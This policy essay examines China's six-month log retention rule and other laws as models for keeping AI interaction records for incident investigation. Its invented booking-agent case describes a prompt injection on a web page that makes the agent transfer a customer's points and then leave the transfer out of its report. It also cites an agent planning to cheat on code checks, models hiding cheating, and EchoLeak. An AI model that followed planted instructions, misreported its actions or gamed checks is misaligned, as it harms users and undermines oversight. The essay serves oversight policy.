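# China's six-month log retention rule as a model for keeping AI interaction records for incident investigation

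## What an AI interaction log is and why investigators need one

An AI interaction log records the requests that people typed into an AI system, the answers and actions that the system produced, and details such as the time and the account. Companies that offer AI systems keep these logs for a while and then delete them, largely on schedules they choose themselves. After an accident or a crime, the log may be the only evidence of why the system did what it did.

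Article 23 of China's Cybersecurity Law, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), requires network operators (the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services) to keep "relevant network logs" for at least six months. A separate article requires a smaller group, the operators of critical information infrastructure such as energy and transport systems, to store personal information and important data in China (data localisation). Article 23 does not mention AI. Could a similar rule work for the companies behind the most capable AI models, and what would a lawmaker have to change?

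### An invented case

Suppose a travel agency offers its customers an AI agent that handles bookings. On 3 March, a customer asks it to move her flight to Friday and gives it the password to her frequent-flyer account. The agent moves the flight but also uses the password to transfer 40,000 of her points to an account she does not recognize. She does not check her balance until 12 May, 70 days later. She complains to the agency, which writes to the company that built the agent. The company replies that it deletes its records after 30 days, which means it deleted the records of her interaction on 2 April.

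Investigators have little to work with, even though nobody has hidden anything. The airline still has a record that someone signed in with the right password and moved the points, but that record fits several explanations. The customer may have phrased her request badly, or the agency's standing instructions may have encouraged the agent to spend points. Text on a web page may have tricked the agent. A software fault may have mixed up two customers' sessions, or a thief may have had the password all along. Each explanation has a different culprit and a different fix, and if a web page tricked the agent, other customers are probably losing points too.

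In this case, the detection delay, or the time between an event and a request for its records, is 70 days. The retention period, or how long the company keeps those records, is 30 days. When the delay is longer than the retention period, the investigator finds nothing. The retention period is hard for a lawmaker to set because nobody knows the delay in advance.

Thirty days is a realistic retention period. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gave it as the default at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* still sets it for models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

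### A web server's line and an agent's record

NIST, the US standards agency, defines a log as "a record of the events occurring within an organization's systems and networks". The access log of a web server is a familiar example. It gains one line each time a browser or other program asks the server for something. In the common format that Apache's *Log Files*, part of the manual for a web server program, sets out, the airline's line for the points transfer would look like this:

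`203.0.113.24 - customer481 [03/Mar/2026:10:42:07 +0000] "POST /points/transfer HTTP/1.1" 200 1873`

From left to right, the fields are the network address of the machine that made the request, a hyphen for a detail the server does not have, the user's name, the time, the request, a status code (200 means success) and the size of the reply in bytes.

Nearly all of this is metadata, which is data about an interaction, such as its time, account and address. Content is what the people and machines exchanged, such as the words the customer typed or the text on the page. The two can overlap, since a web address can contain someone's search terms, but the airline's line has essentially no content, which is normal. Apache's program can also record what goes into and out of the scripts on a server, but according to the manual, that feature is only for testing.

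Metadata can also be misleading. Apache warns that the address in the log line may not be that of the user's machine. Here it would be the address of whatever machine ran the agent's browser. A longer version of the format adds the browser's name and version, but it records whatever the browser reports. So the airline might be unable to tell the agent from the customer using her laptop.

An agent's record is different because an agent is a different kind of program. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several other bodies, describes an agent as a system that pursues a goal with some independence. It uses tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, makes one decision after another in a loop, and determines for itself how to complete the task. A chatbot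 holds a conversation and may also use tools, but mainly to meet a specific request. The guide defines a log as any record that the use of such a system generates, including the model's inputs and outputs, whatever the tools returned, and the metadata. Here, "interaction log" means this wider record, and "network log" means the kind that the airline has.

A shortened interaction log for the invented case might run as follows.

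| Time | Kind of entry | What the entry holds |
|---|---|---|
| 10:31:02 | Metadata | The travel agency's account, a session number, the model version |
| 10:31:02 | System prompt | The agency's standing instructions: help with bookings, ask before spending anything |
| 10:31:05 | User prompt | A request to move the flight to Friday, with the airline user name and password |
| 10:36:15 | Tool output | The text of a fare-comparison page, with a hidden line that orders AI assistants to send 40,000 points to account 5590 |
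| 10:41:50 | Reasoning trace | "A points transfer has to come before the rebooking." |
| 10:42:07 | Tool call | The browser submits the airline's points-transfer form |
| 10:44:30 | Output | A message that the flight is now on Friday |

The entry at 10:42:07 records the same event as the airline's line. The earlier entries show what the airline could not, that someone had planted an instruction on a web page and that the agent read and followed it. Security researchers call this a prompt injection. The last entry helps explain the 70 days, because the message to the customer left out the transfer. The third entry contains the customer's full password. The content that explains an incident is often useful to thieves, so a duty to keep it is harder to defend than a duty to keep lines like the airline's.

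The two kinds of log also differ in size. Apache estimates that an access log grows by a megabyte or more for every 10,000 requests, or about 100 bytes a line. In the security exercises that Dubois and colleagues use as their worked example, an agent could process up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt at a task. At roughly four characters a token, that is about 10 megabytes, the size of about 100,000 lines of the airline's access log. This is a maximum for hard technical problems, and changing a flight booking would take far fewer tokens.

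### What investigators do with the record

Aviation accident investigators sort causes by where they arose, from an organisation's habits down to a pilot's slip. Ezell and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents. System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model and its tools. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly, though the term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

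The theft of the points involves all of these. The planted text is a contextual factor, and an investigator needs the text of the web page to establish it. If the scaffolding had a filter for such text and the filter missed it, that is a system factor, and the investigator needs the filter's own logs. The agent treated a stranger's text as an order, which is an error of understanding, and the investigator needs the reasoning trace to establish that.

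A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes while working towards an answer or an action. It can be very direct evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which one of OpenAI's agents wrote in its trace that it planned to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. But traces can also mislead. The same paper cites research in which traces did not match the process that produced the answer, and a finding that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating. An investigator would want to compare the trace with the tool calls, which is a reason to keep both.

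Without interaction logs, investigators may be unable to determine why an AI system failed. In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories describe what happened. When Ezell and colleagues tried to diagnose it from public material, they could not determine whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had recognised them and complied anyway. They wanted the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces. Public databases of AI incidents would not have helped, because they draw on news articles and voluntary submissions and do not include activity logs.

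A dispute in Australia raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. In September 2026 the Australian government said that an OpenAI agent had hacked the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website of the public health insurance scheme, in June and had reached non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The prime minister said the agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) then reported that archived copies of the site's code directed visitors to an address that required no sign-in, so the agent may have had nothing to get around. OpenAI acknowledged that its models "took actions we did not intend" but did not identify the actions. As of 25 September neither side had released the agent's logs. A list of the agent's requests and the portal's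 replies ought to show which account is right.

At least 85 days passed between the event and the prime minister's statement. A provider that deleted everything after 30 days would have had nothing left to release by then, unless its staff had noticed the event and saved the records.

### Incidents, providers and deployers

A law about incident records needs a definition of an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the usual one, which comes from the OECD. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes certain harms. These are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities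 or the environment. If the harm has not happened but plausibly could, the event is an AI hazard.

The lost points are arguably harm to property, so the case counts as an incident. If the airline had blocked the transfer, the case would have been a hazard. It would probably not be a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act, which requires the harm to property to be serious. The category has limited bearing on record-keeping, because nobody knew there was anything to classify when the records disappeared on 2 April.

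Under the AI Act, the company that built the agent is the provider, the travel agency is the deployer, and the customer is neither. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as one that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Each company may hold records that the other lacks, and the customer, who bore the loss, may hold none.

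### Minimum, maximum and zero

A law can set a minimum retention period, which forbids deleting a record before a certain day, or a maximum, which forbids keeping it after a certain day. It can also set both, such as a minimum of six months and a maximum of a year. In the invented case, the provider deleted the record on 2 April. That would comply with a 30-day maximum but break a six-month minimum, which would require the provider to keep the record until early September. Article 23 of the Chinese law sets only a minimum.

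Some business customers have a zero data retention arrangement, under which the provider keeps nothing. In Anthropic's long-standing version, the company does not store prompts or responses after it returns the answer. However, it may keep data where the law requires it, and it may keep a session flagged by its automated safety systems for up to two years. Because of the first exception, zero data retention does not in principle prevent a logging law from applying, but lawmakers would have to decide whether to override these arrangements.

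The obvious alternative to keeping everything for a fixed time is a preservation hold, an instruction to stop deleting particular records that are needed for an investigation or lawsuit. A hold is much less intrusive, but in the invented case it would have arrived on day 70, after the records had already been deleted.

### Why the Chinese rule attracts attention, and what a law must settle

The Chinese rule looks appealing here because its duty applies before anything has gone wrong, so it does not depend on anyone's suspicion. The period is fixed, so a company, its customers and an investigator can all work out whether a record should still exist. The class of network operators is also wide, as CSET's translation shows, which leaves a company little room to argue that it falls outside. But the law does not define "relevant network logs". On the wording alone, an AI company might keep six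 months of log lines like the airline's, delete every prompt, and claim to have complied.

So the six-month figure, the part that everyone remembers, is only one of six choices that a law on AI logs has to make:

1. Who must keep records. In the invented case this could be the provider, the travel agency or both.
2. What they record. Metadata alone would confirm the transfer, while the planted instruction appears only in the content.
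3. How long they keep it, and whether the law sets a minimum, a maximum or both.
4. Where the logs are, and who holds the keys. The provider may be the natural custodian, but it is also a likely suspect.
5. Who may read them, and on what grounds. The customer, the airline, the police and a safety regulator would each have a different claim, and other customers' conversations sit in the same store.
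6. How to keep the logs secure and complete. The record with the password in it must not leak. Nor should anyone be able to remove an awkward entry unnoticed, and a tamper-evident log, in which an alteration or a deletion leaves a detectable trace, is one way to prevent that.

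## What China's six-month rule requires and how it is enforced

China's log rule is one clause in a list of basic security duties. Under Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law, a network operator must write internal security rules and name someone responsible for security. It must also defend its network against viruses and intrusions, classify its data, back up important data and use encryption. The logging clause, in CSET's translation, requires operators to take technical measures to "monitor and record network operational status and cybersecurity incidents" and keep relevant network logs for at least six months "in accordance with regulations".

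The article also states the purpose of all these duties, which is to protect networks from interference, damage and unauthorized access, and to prevent data from being leaked, stolen or falsified. That purpose is narrower than explaining why a service did what it did. In the invented case of the stolen points, the agent signed in with the right password and submitted an ordinary form. The airline's network worked as designed, so it is not clear that Article 23 was meant to record any of this.

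Much of the older writing on the law calls the rule Article 21(3), its number in the 2016 text, which took effect on 1 June 2017. In October 2025 the legislature amended the law, with effect from 1 January 2026. The amendment added two articles before the log rule, which became Article 23(3) but kept its wording. One of the new articles, Article 20, commits the state to support AI research and to strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision, but it does not require AI companies to keep records.

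Article 23 is part of what CSET translates as the ranked cybersecurity protection system. The system has five ranks, based on how much harm a successful attack would do. At rank one, an attack would harm particular people or organisations but not public order or national security. At rank three, it would seriously threaten public order or pose some threat to national security, and at rank five it would threaten national security to an exceptional degree. An operator grades its systems and applies the protections that national standards set for each rank. The six-month minimum applies at every rank, to a small shop's ordering system as well as a national payment network.

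Six months is a minimum, and the main limit on keeping logs longer is China's Personal Information Protection Law, which lets a company keep personal information only for the shortest time its purpose requires, unless another law or regulation provides otherwise. Article 23 provides that exception for the first six months. After that, a company needs its own reason to keep logs that contain personal information.

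### From 60 days to six months

Earlier Chinese rules set a shorter retention period and had a much clearer list of what to record. The *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (2000, translated by DigiChina) is a decree by the State Council, China's cabinet. Article 14 required online news, publishing and bulletin-board services to record what they published, when they published it and the internet address or domain name. Companies that connected people to the internet had to record when each user was online, the user's account, the address or domain name and the telephone number the user dialled from. Both kinds of company had to keep these records for 60 days and give them to state bodies that lawfully requested them. A company that failed to do so faced no fine under the decree, but it faced an order to correct the failure and, in grave cases, a suspension of its business or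 a temporary closure of its website.

The *Regulations on Administration of Business Premises for Internet Access Services*, as reproduced by China Daily (2015), required internet cafés to check customers' identity documents, record their log-on information and keep both for the same minimum of 60 days, for the culture authorities and the police.

In 2005 the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, extended the duty to almost every organisation with an internet connection. Its decree, translated by DigiChina as *Regulations on Internet Security Protection Technology Measures* (2005), took effect in March 2006. The basic records, listed in Article 7, are login and logout times, account numbers, callers' telephone numbers, internet addresses or domain names, and system maintenance logs. Article 8 also required access providers to record which internal address, and so which customer,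 was behind a public address. Without that record, the public address in a website's log would not identify a customer who shared it with others. Article 13 required systems that could keep all these records for at least 60 days.

The 2005 decree also required news sites, publishers and bulletin boards to keep what they published and record when they published it. *New Rules to Increase Government Surveillance of Internet News Go Into Effect* (2006), from the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, gave this part the most weight. So for more than two decades Chinese law has required companies to keep content, but this was content they had made public. The same decree barred companies from using its required technical measures to violate the confidentiality of users' communications. A chatbot prompt seems closer to a private message than to a news article, so the old content rule is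 a weak precedent for keeping prompts.

The six-month figure appeared while the legislature was drafting the Cybersecurity Law. USITO's *Second Draft of the Cyber Security Law Open for Comment* listed it among the main changes in the July 2016 draft, under the heading of clarifying operators' accountability. That heading states an aim, but neither it nor the law explains why the period is six months.

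The change would have mattered in the invented case, because a 60-day rule would have let the provider delete the record of 3 March on 2 May, ten days before the customer noticed that her points were gone.

### What counts as a relevant network log

The retention period tripled, but the rule no longer lists what operators must record. Article 23 refers to "relevant network logs" without defining them. Because it says "in accordance with regulations", operators have to look for the details in other documents, such as the 2005 decree and GB/T 22239-2019, the national standard that sets out the protections for each rank.

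From rank two up, that standard calls for audit records that cover every user and capture important user actions and security events. Each record should include the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. The operator should also back up the records and protect them from unexpected deletion, alteration or overwriting.

These are event records. In the case of the stolen points, they would show that the agent's session submitted a transfer at 10:42:07 and that the transfer succeeded. They have no field for the hidden instruction on the fare-comparison page, the agent's reasoning, or the message to the customer that didn't mention the transfer.

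A regulator could perhaps argue that an AI system's prompts and outputs are relevant logs too. "Relevant" can be read broadly, and an AI provider that had suffered a prompt injection attack would find it hard to record the "incident" without recording the text that caused it. But this argument works only for incidents that the provider has already recognised. Neither Article 23 nor the standard's list clearly requires an operator to keep the content of ordinary conversations.

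### Five neighbouring articles

The Cybersecurity Law sets out the duty to keep logs and the duty to store data in China in separate articles, which bind different parties. Summaries of the law often conflate the log duty with other duties, especially the data storage duty.

| Subject | Number in 2016 | Number since 2026 | Who must act | What the article requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 21 | 23 | All network operators | Keep relevant network logs for at least six months |
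| Real names | 24 | 26 | Operators that provide internet or phone access, domain names, publishing or messaging | Refuse service to users who do not give their true identity |
| Help to the state | 28 | 30 | All network operators | Give technical support to police and national security agencies |
| Official use of information | 30 | 32 | Government departments | Use information from cybersecurity work only for cybersecurity |
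| Localisation | 37 | 39 | Operators of critical information infrastructure | Store personal information and important data in mainland China |
| Banned content | 47 | 49 | All network operators | Stop and delete it, keep records and report it |

Article 39 on localisation differs from the log rule in almost every respect. It binds only operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure could severely endanger national security or the public. It covers personal information and important data they collect or generate while operating in mainland China. It sets no retention period and does not mention logs. An operator that truly needs to send such data abroad for business reasons must generally pass a security assessment first.

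Article 23 requires an online shop that is not classed as critical to keep its logs for six months. Neither article restricts where it stores them, though other Chinese data laws have their own controls on exports. An electricity company that runs critical systems must follow both articles, which overlap where its logs contain personal information, such as customers' names and addresses. If the same company used an AI model to answer customers, the prompts would often contain personal information. Article 39 would require the company to store those prompts in China for as long as it kept them, but would not set a minimum period for keeping them. A country could copy either article without the other.

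Article 26, on real names, affects how useful a log is because a log entry usually identifies an account, and an investigator can link that account to a person only if someone checked who opened it. The article applies to listed services, including "information publication" and instant messaging, but the list does not name AI chatbots.

Article 30 requires operators to give "technical support and assistance" to police and national security agencies that are lawfully investigating crimes or safeguarding national security. It does not mention logs, a court order or any limit on how much the agencies may ask for. Other Chinese laws govern how police collect evidence, but Article 30 itself is less specific than the 2000 decree, which tied the handover of particular records to a lawful inquiry.

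Under Article 32, government departments may use information they obtain while carrying out cybersecurity duties only for cybersecurity purposes. If an inspector copied a company's logs to check its defences, the department could not, on this wording, pass them to the tax office. The limit is narrow because it depends on how the information was obtained. It does not obviously cover logs that the police obtain through Article 30 for a criminal investigation.

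Article 49 comes closest of the five to requiring operators to keep content. When an operator discovers that a user has published something the law bans, it must stop the transmission, delete the material, prevent it from spreading, keep "relevant records" and report the matter. Because the duty begins on discovery, it works like a preservation hold, though the article sets no retention period. Chinese law bans a very wide category of information, including political speech. The 2000 decree's list included obscenity, fraud-like rumours and opposition to the basic principles of the constitution. A lawmaker elsewhere who wanted records of AI incidents would have no reason to copy this broad category.

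### Penalties before and after the amendment

Until the end of 2025, an operator that broke the log rule for the first time, without causing harm, received a warning and an order to correct the failure. The authorities could fine it only if it refused to comply or if its failure had consequences such as harm to cybersecurity. Under Article 61 of the amended law, they may fine such an operator immediately.

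| Situation | Until the end of 2025 (old Article 59) | Since 1 January 2026 (Article 61) |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, no harm | Order to correct and a warning | Order to correct and a warning, with an optional fine of 10,000–50,000 yuan |
| Refusal to correct, or harm to cybersecurity | 10,000–100,000 yuan, plus 5,000–50,000 yuan for the manager responsible | 50,000–500,000 yuan, plus 10,000–100,000 yuan for each person responsible |
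| Severe consequences, such as a large data leak | No separate level | 500,000–2 million yuan, plus 50,000–200,000 yuan for each person responsible |
| Exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | No separate level | 2–10 million yuan, plus 200,000–1 million yuan for each person responsible |

At CSET's exchange rate of 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the new fine for a first failure is about $1,500 to $7,400, and the highest fine for a company is about $1.5 million.

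These penalties apply to all the duties in Article 23, and the law sets no separate penalty for missing logs. The fines rise with the harm that a failure causes. That makes sense for a missing firewall, which can let an attacker in, but it fits missing logs poorly, because they rarely cause a data leak and instead prevent people from working out how one happened. So the higher fines may be hard to apply to a company whose only failure was to delete its logs, even if the deletion ruined an important investigation. For a large AI company, a fine of $7,400 would also be trivial compared with the cost of storing the logs or the damages that a complete log might expose it to.

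China's Criminal Law fills part of this gap. Article 286-1 makes it a crime for a network service provider to neglect its security duties, ignore an official order to correct the failure, and so cause one of several results. One of these is the loss of evidence in a criminal case, if the circumstances are serious. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The offence treats lost evidence as a harm in itself, but it does not cover a company that deletes its logs before receiving such an order.

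### Who has been punished

Several authorities enforce the law, including the national and local offices of the cyberspace administration, which also supervises online content, and the police's network security departments. New police inspection rules took effect on 1 October 2026, replacing those from 2018. According to Xinhua's *公安部发布《公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法》* (2026), they let the police inspect network operators and companies that process data, both online and on site. Only police at city level or above may organise remote tests for weaknesses in a system. Officers must keep secret any personal information or business secrets they learn, and should try to hold joint inspections with other departments to reduce the burden on companies.

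In Yangtse Evening Post's *公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026), a notice from the Ministry of Public Security, the police reported handling 38,000 administrative cases in their 2026 campaign against companies and other bodies that had neglected their duties. The total combines network security, data security and personal information protection, and the ministry did not report how many of the cases involved logs.

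One of the ten cases in the notice mentions logs. In April 2026, police in Qingdao found that criminals had taken over a technology company's platform and were using it to make scam phone calls. The company had no firewall or intrusion detection, its administrator accounts had weaknesses, and it had not kept network logs as the rules required. The police imposed an administrative penalty, but the notice does not give the amount of any fine. It describes the failures together as problems that the criminals exploited. Missing logs would not have let the criminals in, but might have hidden the intrusion or made the callers harder to trace. The police did not report either effect.

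The cyberspace office of Shandong, the province that includes Qingdao, published a case of its own in September 2026. 水母网's *山东省网信办通报3起网络执法典型案例* (2026), a report on a local news site, describes a logistics company whose website let any visitor browse its internal files, including personal information. The company had also kept its logs for less than six months. The office gave it a warning and a fine of unstated size. The other companies in the same notice had left data exposed but had no reported log failure, and they received only warnings. Perhaps the short logs led to the fine, though the logistics company also had other failures, including a lack of proper internal security rules.

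In both cases, inspectors seem to have come because of a security flaw and then cited logging failures along with other violations. Neither notice reports that an investigator needed a record and could not find it.

The authorities do not always use their new power to fine at once. In November 2026 the police reported a case in Ningde, a city in Fujian, under the amended Articles 23 and 61. A company's weak management had created a risk that unauthorized people could reach its core equipment. Xinhua's *网警依法查处2起不履行安全保护义务案* (2026) reports that the company received a warning and an order to correct the problem by a deadline. The case did not involve logs, but the penalty came from the same provision that covers them.

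Fines can also depend on where a company is. In 2020, before the new fines were introduced, the police forces of Shanghai and three neighbouring provinces agreed on one penalty scale for 18 kinds of violation of the Cybersecurity Law, so that similar cases would have similar results across the region. The Shanghai Bureau of Justice's *长三角区域公安机关网络安全管理行政处罚裁量基准一体化* presents this as a model for other regions.

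The case that comes closest to punishing a company for lost evidence was about identity checks. A company in Yancheng, Jiangsu province, rented out servers without verifying its customers' identities. The police penalised it and ordered it to change, but it did not do so in time. Several people then lost money to fraud, and evidence in a criminal case was lost. Legal Daily's *公安部网安局发布拒不履行信息网络安全管理义务案例* (2026) reports that a court convicted the company's legal representative under Article 286-1 and sentenced him or her to eight months in prison, suspended for a year, and a fine of 10,000 yuan. The missing evidence may have been the names of the people who had rented the servers. If so, six months of complete logs would have led the police to an account but not to the person who rented the server.

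### Whether the rule helps investigators

There appears to be no published study of whether the six-month rule helps solve cases in China. Such a study would have to count the investigations that needed old logs and find out how often the logs existed, preferably before and after 2017. Enforcement notices cannot answer this question because authorities choose them to warn other companies, and would have no reason to include a case in which the logs existed and were useful.

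One case in the police ministry's list does show a limit of the rule. In April 2025 an employee of a technology company in Ningxia uploaded sensitive details of a system he maintained, including its network structure and defences, to a public code-sharing site. The police found them about 15 months later, in July 2026. The company could lawfully have deleted its logs of the upload about nine months before that. The upload was still publicly visible and the police identified the employee, but their notice does not mention whether they used any logs. The company's logs might also have shown whether anyone had used the information to attack the system.

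In *サイバー空間における事後追跡上の障害に関する実態調査* (2025), Japan's National Police Agency surveyed cases from 2024 in which suspects had used the internet and the police had not yet caught them. Across 635 cases, officers reported 687 obstacles to tracing the suspects. The most common was a link to a foreign country, with 208, followed by missing logs and similar records, with 153, or 22%. The missing-records category covers more than communication logs, which made up only 74 of the 224 missing items that officers listed.

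Japan's National Police Agency concluded that requiring companies to keep communication logs for 18 months would remove most of the obstacles caused by missing logs. At the time, the country's guidelines allowed telecoms companies to keep such logs for about six months in general, and for about a year if they had a business need. The survey is therefore some evidence for a duty like China's, and some evidence that six months is too short. However, it covered only unsolved cases and no AI systems, and it can't be used to estimate how many suspects the police would have caught with longer logs.

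### How the rule reaches AI services

Article 23 applies to AI companies, although it does not mention them. A company that offers a chatbot over the internet in mainland China provides a network service, so it counts as a network operator and must keep its relevant network logs for six months. Since 2023, Chinese regulators have also issued rules specifically for AI. Several of these refer to logs, mostly to repeat the general duty or add a particular event that must be recorded.

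The earliest of them, the 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", cover services that generate or alter text, images, sound and video. Article 16 requires providers to label what their systems produce and to save "log information" in line with existing laws and regulations, but it does not specify how long to keep the logs or which fields to record. Providers must also check users' inputs and the results for illegal material, but that duty does not itself require them to keep the prompts.

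The interim measures on generative AI, also from 2023, encourage providers to keep less. Under Article 11, providers must protect users' inputs and usage records, and must not unlawfully keep any that could identify the user. But under Article 14, a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must act against the user, for instance by restricting the account, keep the relevant records and report the matter. Those records would presumably include the offending prompts. Here too, the duty to keep content depends on the provider noticing something wrong.

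The clearest six-month rule for AI is in Article 9 of China's measures on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must normally put a visible or audible label on content that might mislead people, such as a realistic video. If a user asks for an unlabelled version, for example to use in a film, the provider may supply it once the user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling the content and using it properly. The provider must then keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the content.

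The article requires the provider to record an event and a recipient, but not to keep the video or the prompt that produced it. Suppose a fake video of a politician appears four months later without a label. The provider's log might show that 3,000 accounts had received unlabelled videos that month, but not which account had received this one. The measures partly address this by also requiring providers to put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a number for the content. An investigator can match the file to the log if that number is still in the file and the provider logged it, but someone who wanted to deceive people could remove the metadata first.

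Technical standards give more detail on how providers should run their services. TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, advised providers to suspend service to a user who enters illegal or harmful prompts three times in a row or five times in one day. To follow this advice, a provider needs a running count of flagged prompts for each account, which is also an event record but has to last only a day. The national standard that followed in 2025, GB/T 45654, is recommended, as the "T" in its number indicates, so it does not bind companies as a law does.

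China's July 2026 rules on human-like AI cover services such as companion chatbots. The December 2025 draft required providers to keep network logs "in accordance with law", which leads back to Article 23, and to let users delete their chat histories. These requirements are compatible only if network logs exclude the conversations themselves. Under this reading, if a chatbot encouraged a user to harm herself and she deleted the chat, the provider's log would still show that she had signed in and when they had talked, but not what the chatbot had written.

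AI agents have the greatest need for detailed records but are covered by the least binding measures. Chinese authorities issued opinions and guidelines on agents in 2026, but under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal government rules can create penalties. A company that keeps no record of its agents' tool calls would therefore face a fine only if this also broke a binding rule such as Article 23. To apply Article 23, the authorities would have to argue that tool calls are "relevant network logs", and the law does not settle whether they are.

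## Which companies and AI systems the duty should cover

In the invented case of the stolen points, China's and India's rules would each require both the agent's provider and the travel agency to keep logs. The EU's AI Act also has a six-month log rule, but it would bind neither company because it covers only certain high-risk uses of AI, and booking flights is not one of them. California and New York regulate only the developers of the most powerful models.

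| Law | Who must act | What it requires | Effect in the stolen-points case |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Cybersecurity Law | All network operators | Relevant network logs for at least six months | Binds the provider and the travel agency |
| India's CERT-In directions | Service providers, data centres, companies and government bodies | Logs of all their computer systems for 180 days | Binds both |
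| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | The system's automatic logs for at least six months | Binds neither |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Mainly safety frameworks and incident reports | Binds the provider only if it develops such models, and the theft is too small to report |

### India's wide rule and two narrow American ones

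India's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) is the government agency that handles cyber incidents. Its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require every service provider, intermediary, data centre, company and government organisation to switch on logs for all their computer systems. They must keep the logs in India for a rolling 180 days and hand them over when they report an incident or when CERT-In asks.

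According to the directions, CERT-In had found that the information it needed to analyse and investigate incidents was sometimes missing. This reason fits incident investigation better than the stated purpose of the Chinese rule. Companies must report incidents within six hours of noticing them, and the list of reportable incidents includes malicious or suspicious activity affecting AI systems. That arguably covers an instruction planted on a web page, but probably not an agent misunderstanding its user.

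Such a wide order leaves companies unsure what to record. CERT-In later published answers to common questions that, according to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, name web server, mail, database and application logs, among others, but the list is not exhaustive. According to Khaitan & Co's *Decoding the new CERT-In Directions*, the logs a company should keep also depend on its sector. The digital rights group EFF objected that the order was unclear about which systems it covered and could give the government access to more user data. An AI company could reasonably read "application logs" as including or excluding prompts.

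The American laws are much narrower. New York's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will apply its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the four kinds of event that developers must report in California, a definition that New York has adopted. Three involve actual harm, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. California gives developers 15 days to report an event, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

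A developer could hardly report such a deception without the logs that reveal it, so these laws give developers a reason to keep some logs. But the duty to report begins only when a developer knows of an incident, and one that deleted its logs early might never learn of it.

### Three articles of the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers system design in one article and record keeping in two others. Article 12, the design article, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitoring by the provider and the deployer.

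The article lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. These must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out for themselves which events are relevant. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act prescribes no fields for an agent's tool calls, changes to its memory or tasks it delegates to other agents.

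Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, gives deployers the same duty. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period for either.

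Both articles apply only to logs under the company's control, and neither requires a company to take control of its logs. A provider could therefore comply while keeping no logs itself, by building a system that stores them all on the deployer's server. Investigators would then depend entirely on the deployer.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and in July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

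If a provider has put a type of system on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling that type without the log duty until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Software companies change their products constantly, so the exemption may not last long in practice. However, the regulation does not settle whether replacing the underlying model with a newer one counts as a significant change in design, and a provider that wanted to avoid the log duty would have a good reason to launch in November 2027.

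### Chatbots and general-purpose models

A general-purpose chatbot normally falls outside all three articles, because the Act classifies most systems by their intended purpose. Annex III lists purposes such as recruitment, education, migration control and biometric identification. A company that offers a chatbot for answering questions and drafting emails does not intend it for any of these purposes, however capable the model is.

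The classification can change if a customer uses the chatbot for a new purpose. An employer that set up an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants would probably become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and take on the log duties that follow. The company that made the chatbot would normally have to help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the whole duty with the employer.

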